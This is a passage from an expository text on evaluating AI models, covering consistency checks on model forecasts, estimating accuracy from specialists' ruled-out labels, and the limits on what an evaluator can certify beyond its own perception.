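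Adding more consistency checks can't show that a source's answers are accurate. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* for tests based on theorems that cover every implication of consistency for a given set of answers. For example, a set of forecasts gives bettors no guaranteed profit if and only if some set of valid probabilities fits all of them. A source that passes this test can't fail any other consistency test on the same answers, but the probabilities that fit its answers may still be far from the truth.

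Whether a model passes these checks can also depend on how the evaluator asks. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share to GPT-OSS-120B in one request, its contradictions almost disappeared. In separate sessions, even an irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% increased them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models scored excellently on two simple checks that compared the probabilities given to different outcomes of the same event. If the models gave those probabilities in one answer, the checks would have been much easier to pass than checks across separate sessions.

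Evaluators can apply the same checks to people. Andrews describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided a series of budgets between two goods. Its choices were contradictory if it chose one combination of goods when it could afford another, then chose the other when the first was cheaper. On an index where 1 means no contradictions, the model averaged above 0.997, higher than people in comparable experiments. But contradictions are easier to avoid with only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

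A fair comparison between people and models has to account for memory. A person who has just given an event a 70% chance can easily give its opposite 30%, while a model in a new session has no record of its first answer. The evaluator can separate the two questions by a few weeks or, if the correct answer is a fixed fact, ask different people. Asking different people doesn't work well for forecasts, because two people with different information can give different probabilities without either making a mistake.

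### Learning from ruled-out answers

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A patient's symptoms might point to any of ten diseases, each in a different field, and each specialist may know only whether the patient has the disease in their own field. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure a model's accuracy from such limited answers.

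For each question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the evaluator has a ruled-out label, which identifies one wrong option.

Let K be the number of options and A the model's accuracy. Since the evaluator picks specialists at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. When the model is right, it never chooses the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it chooses that option with probability 1 / (K − 1). The share h of questions on which it chooses the ruled-out option is therefore

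h = (1 − A) / (K − 1), so that A = 1 − (K − 1) × h.

Yin and colleagues write this formula as A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option. The two forms are equivalent because q = 1 − h. If a model choosing among ten options picks the ruled-out one 3% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 9 × 0.03, or 73%.

Multiplying by nine also multiplies the random error in h by nine. To match the precision of a given number of full answers, the evaluator needs

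1 + (K − 2) / A

times as many ruled-out labels. Here that is 1 + 8 / 0.73, or about 12. With four options and a model that is 90% accurate, it is only 3.2.

If an evaluator asks one random specialist about a single option on each of 1,000 ten-option questions, about 100 will say the option is correct and 900 will rule it out. Each yes gives the full answer, and the 900 ruled-out options together give about as much information as 75 more full answers. The evaluator therefore has the equivalent of about 175 full answers, enough to measure the model's accuracy to within about 6.6 percentage points.

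An evaluator testing only one model can do much better by sending each question to the specialist whose field covers the model's answer. That specialist's yes or no shows whether the model was right, so 1,000 questions yield 1,000 full verdicts. Picking specialists at random instead lets the evaluator collect the labels once, before knowing what any model will answer, and use them for every model.

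The same multiplication magnifies specialists' mistakes. Suppose 1% of the ruled-out options are actually correct. The 73% model chooses those options 73% of the time, which raises h from 3% to 3.7% and lowers its estimated accuracy to about 67%. The estimate would instead be too high if specialists chose for themselves which options to rule out and mostly picked ones that no model would choose. If this halved h, the estimate would rise to 86.5%.

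Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out labels from known answers, so their experiments test the mathematics but not how well specialists rule out answers. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of general knowledge, GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% on the full set. Estimates from 300 ruled-out labels averaged 77.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining 300 full answers with nine times as many ruled-out labels gave 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

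The method was less useful when there were many options and the model was weak. In one test, a model classified Japanese company reports into 16 industries. Its accuracy was estimated at 19% from the sampled full answers and 11% from the ruled-out labels alone. The second estimate had a standard error of about 16 points, which made it almost uninformative. On summaries of medical papers, the two estimates were much closer, at 70.4% and 68.8%.

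Yin and colleagues also used scores from ruled-out labels to guide programs that automatically design AI agents. On three tests, the resulting agents beat designs made by hand. However, the researchers tried two ways of scoring for each program and reported the better one, which may have inflated the results. The experiments also didn't include specialists who were unsure, made mistakes or had overlapping fields, as real ones may.

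### What an evaluator cannot perceive

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluator can't certify a distinction it can't perceive. Mahran groups inputs that an agent can't tell apart. Anything the agent computes from what it perceives must be the same for every input in a group. For example, a judge who can't tell a correct proof from a subtly flawed one will give both the same mark.

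A model that can make every distinction the evaluator makes can therefore pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as each question has an acceptable answer. A pass proves at most that the model distinguishes as much as the evaluator does, so it can't show how much more the model distinguishes. Mahran also separates the ability to tell inputs apart from the ability to do a task well, since a program that only copies its input can tell every input from every other.

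The central step is hard to dispute because it nearly follows from the definitions, but it limits evaluators less than it may seem to. The beginner who compares Leela's ratings can't tell a winning position from a losing one, but can prove that the program has made a mistake by seeing two boards and their ratings side by side. Mahran's theory allows for this by treating two inputs shown together as a new input, so its limit on judging each position separately doesn't apply to the pair.

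Help can also change what an evaluator perceives. The retina specialists in an earlier section found cases through discussion that they had missed when they voted. In Mahran's terms, a photograph with an arrow on it is a different input from the same photograph without one. A model that points to its evidence may therefore get credit for a finding that its evaluator would otherwise have missed.

The theory also explains why specialists are worth combining. Each of the ten can separate only one option from the other nine, but together they can identify the correct answer. A second cardiologist who sees exactly what the first one sees would add nothing. The theory assumes that an agent always gives the same reply to the same input, so this conclusion leaves out random mistakes. Voting can remove those mistakes even when every voter sees the same things, as it did for the three annotators.

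The limit matters most when the evaluator doesn't have the evidence. If a program correctly detects an abnormality that radiologists don't see on a chest X-ray, they would count it as a false alarm, and only a CT scan could prove the program right.
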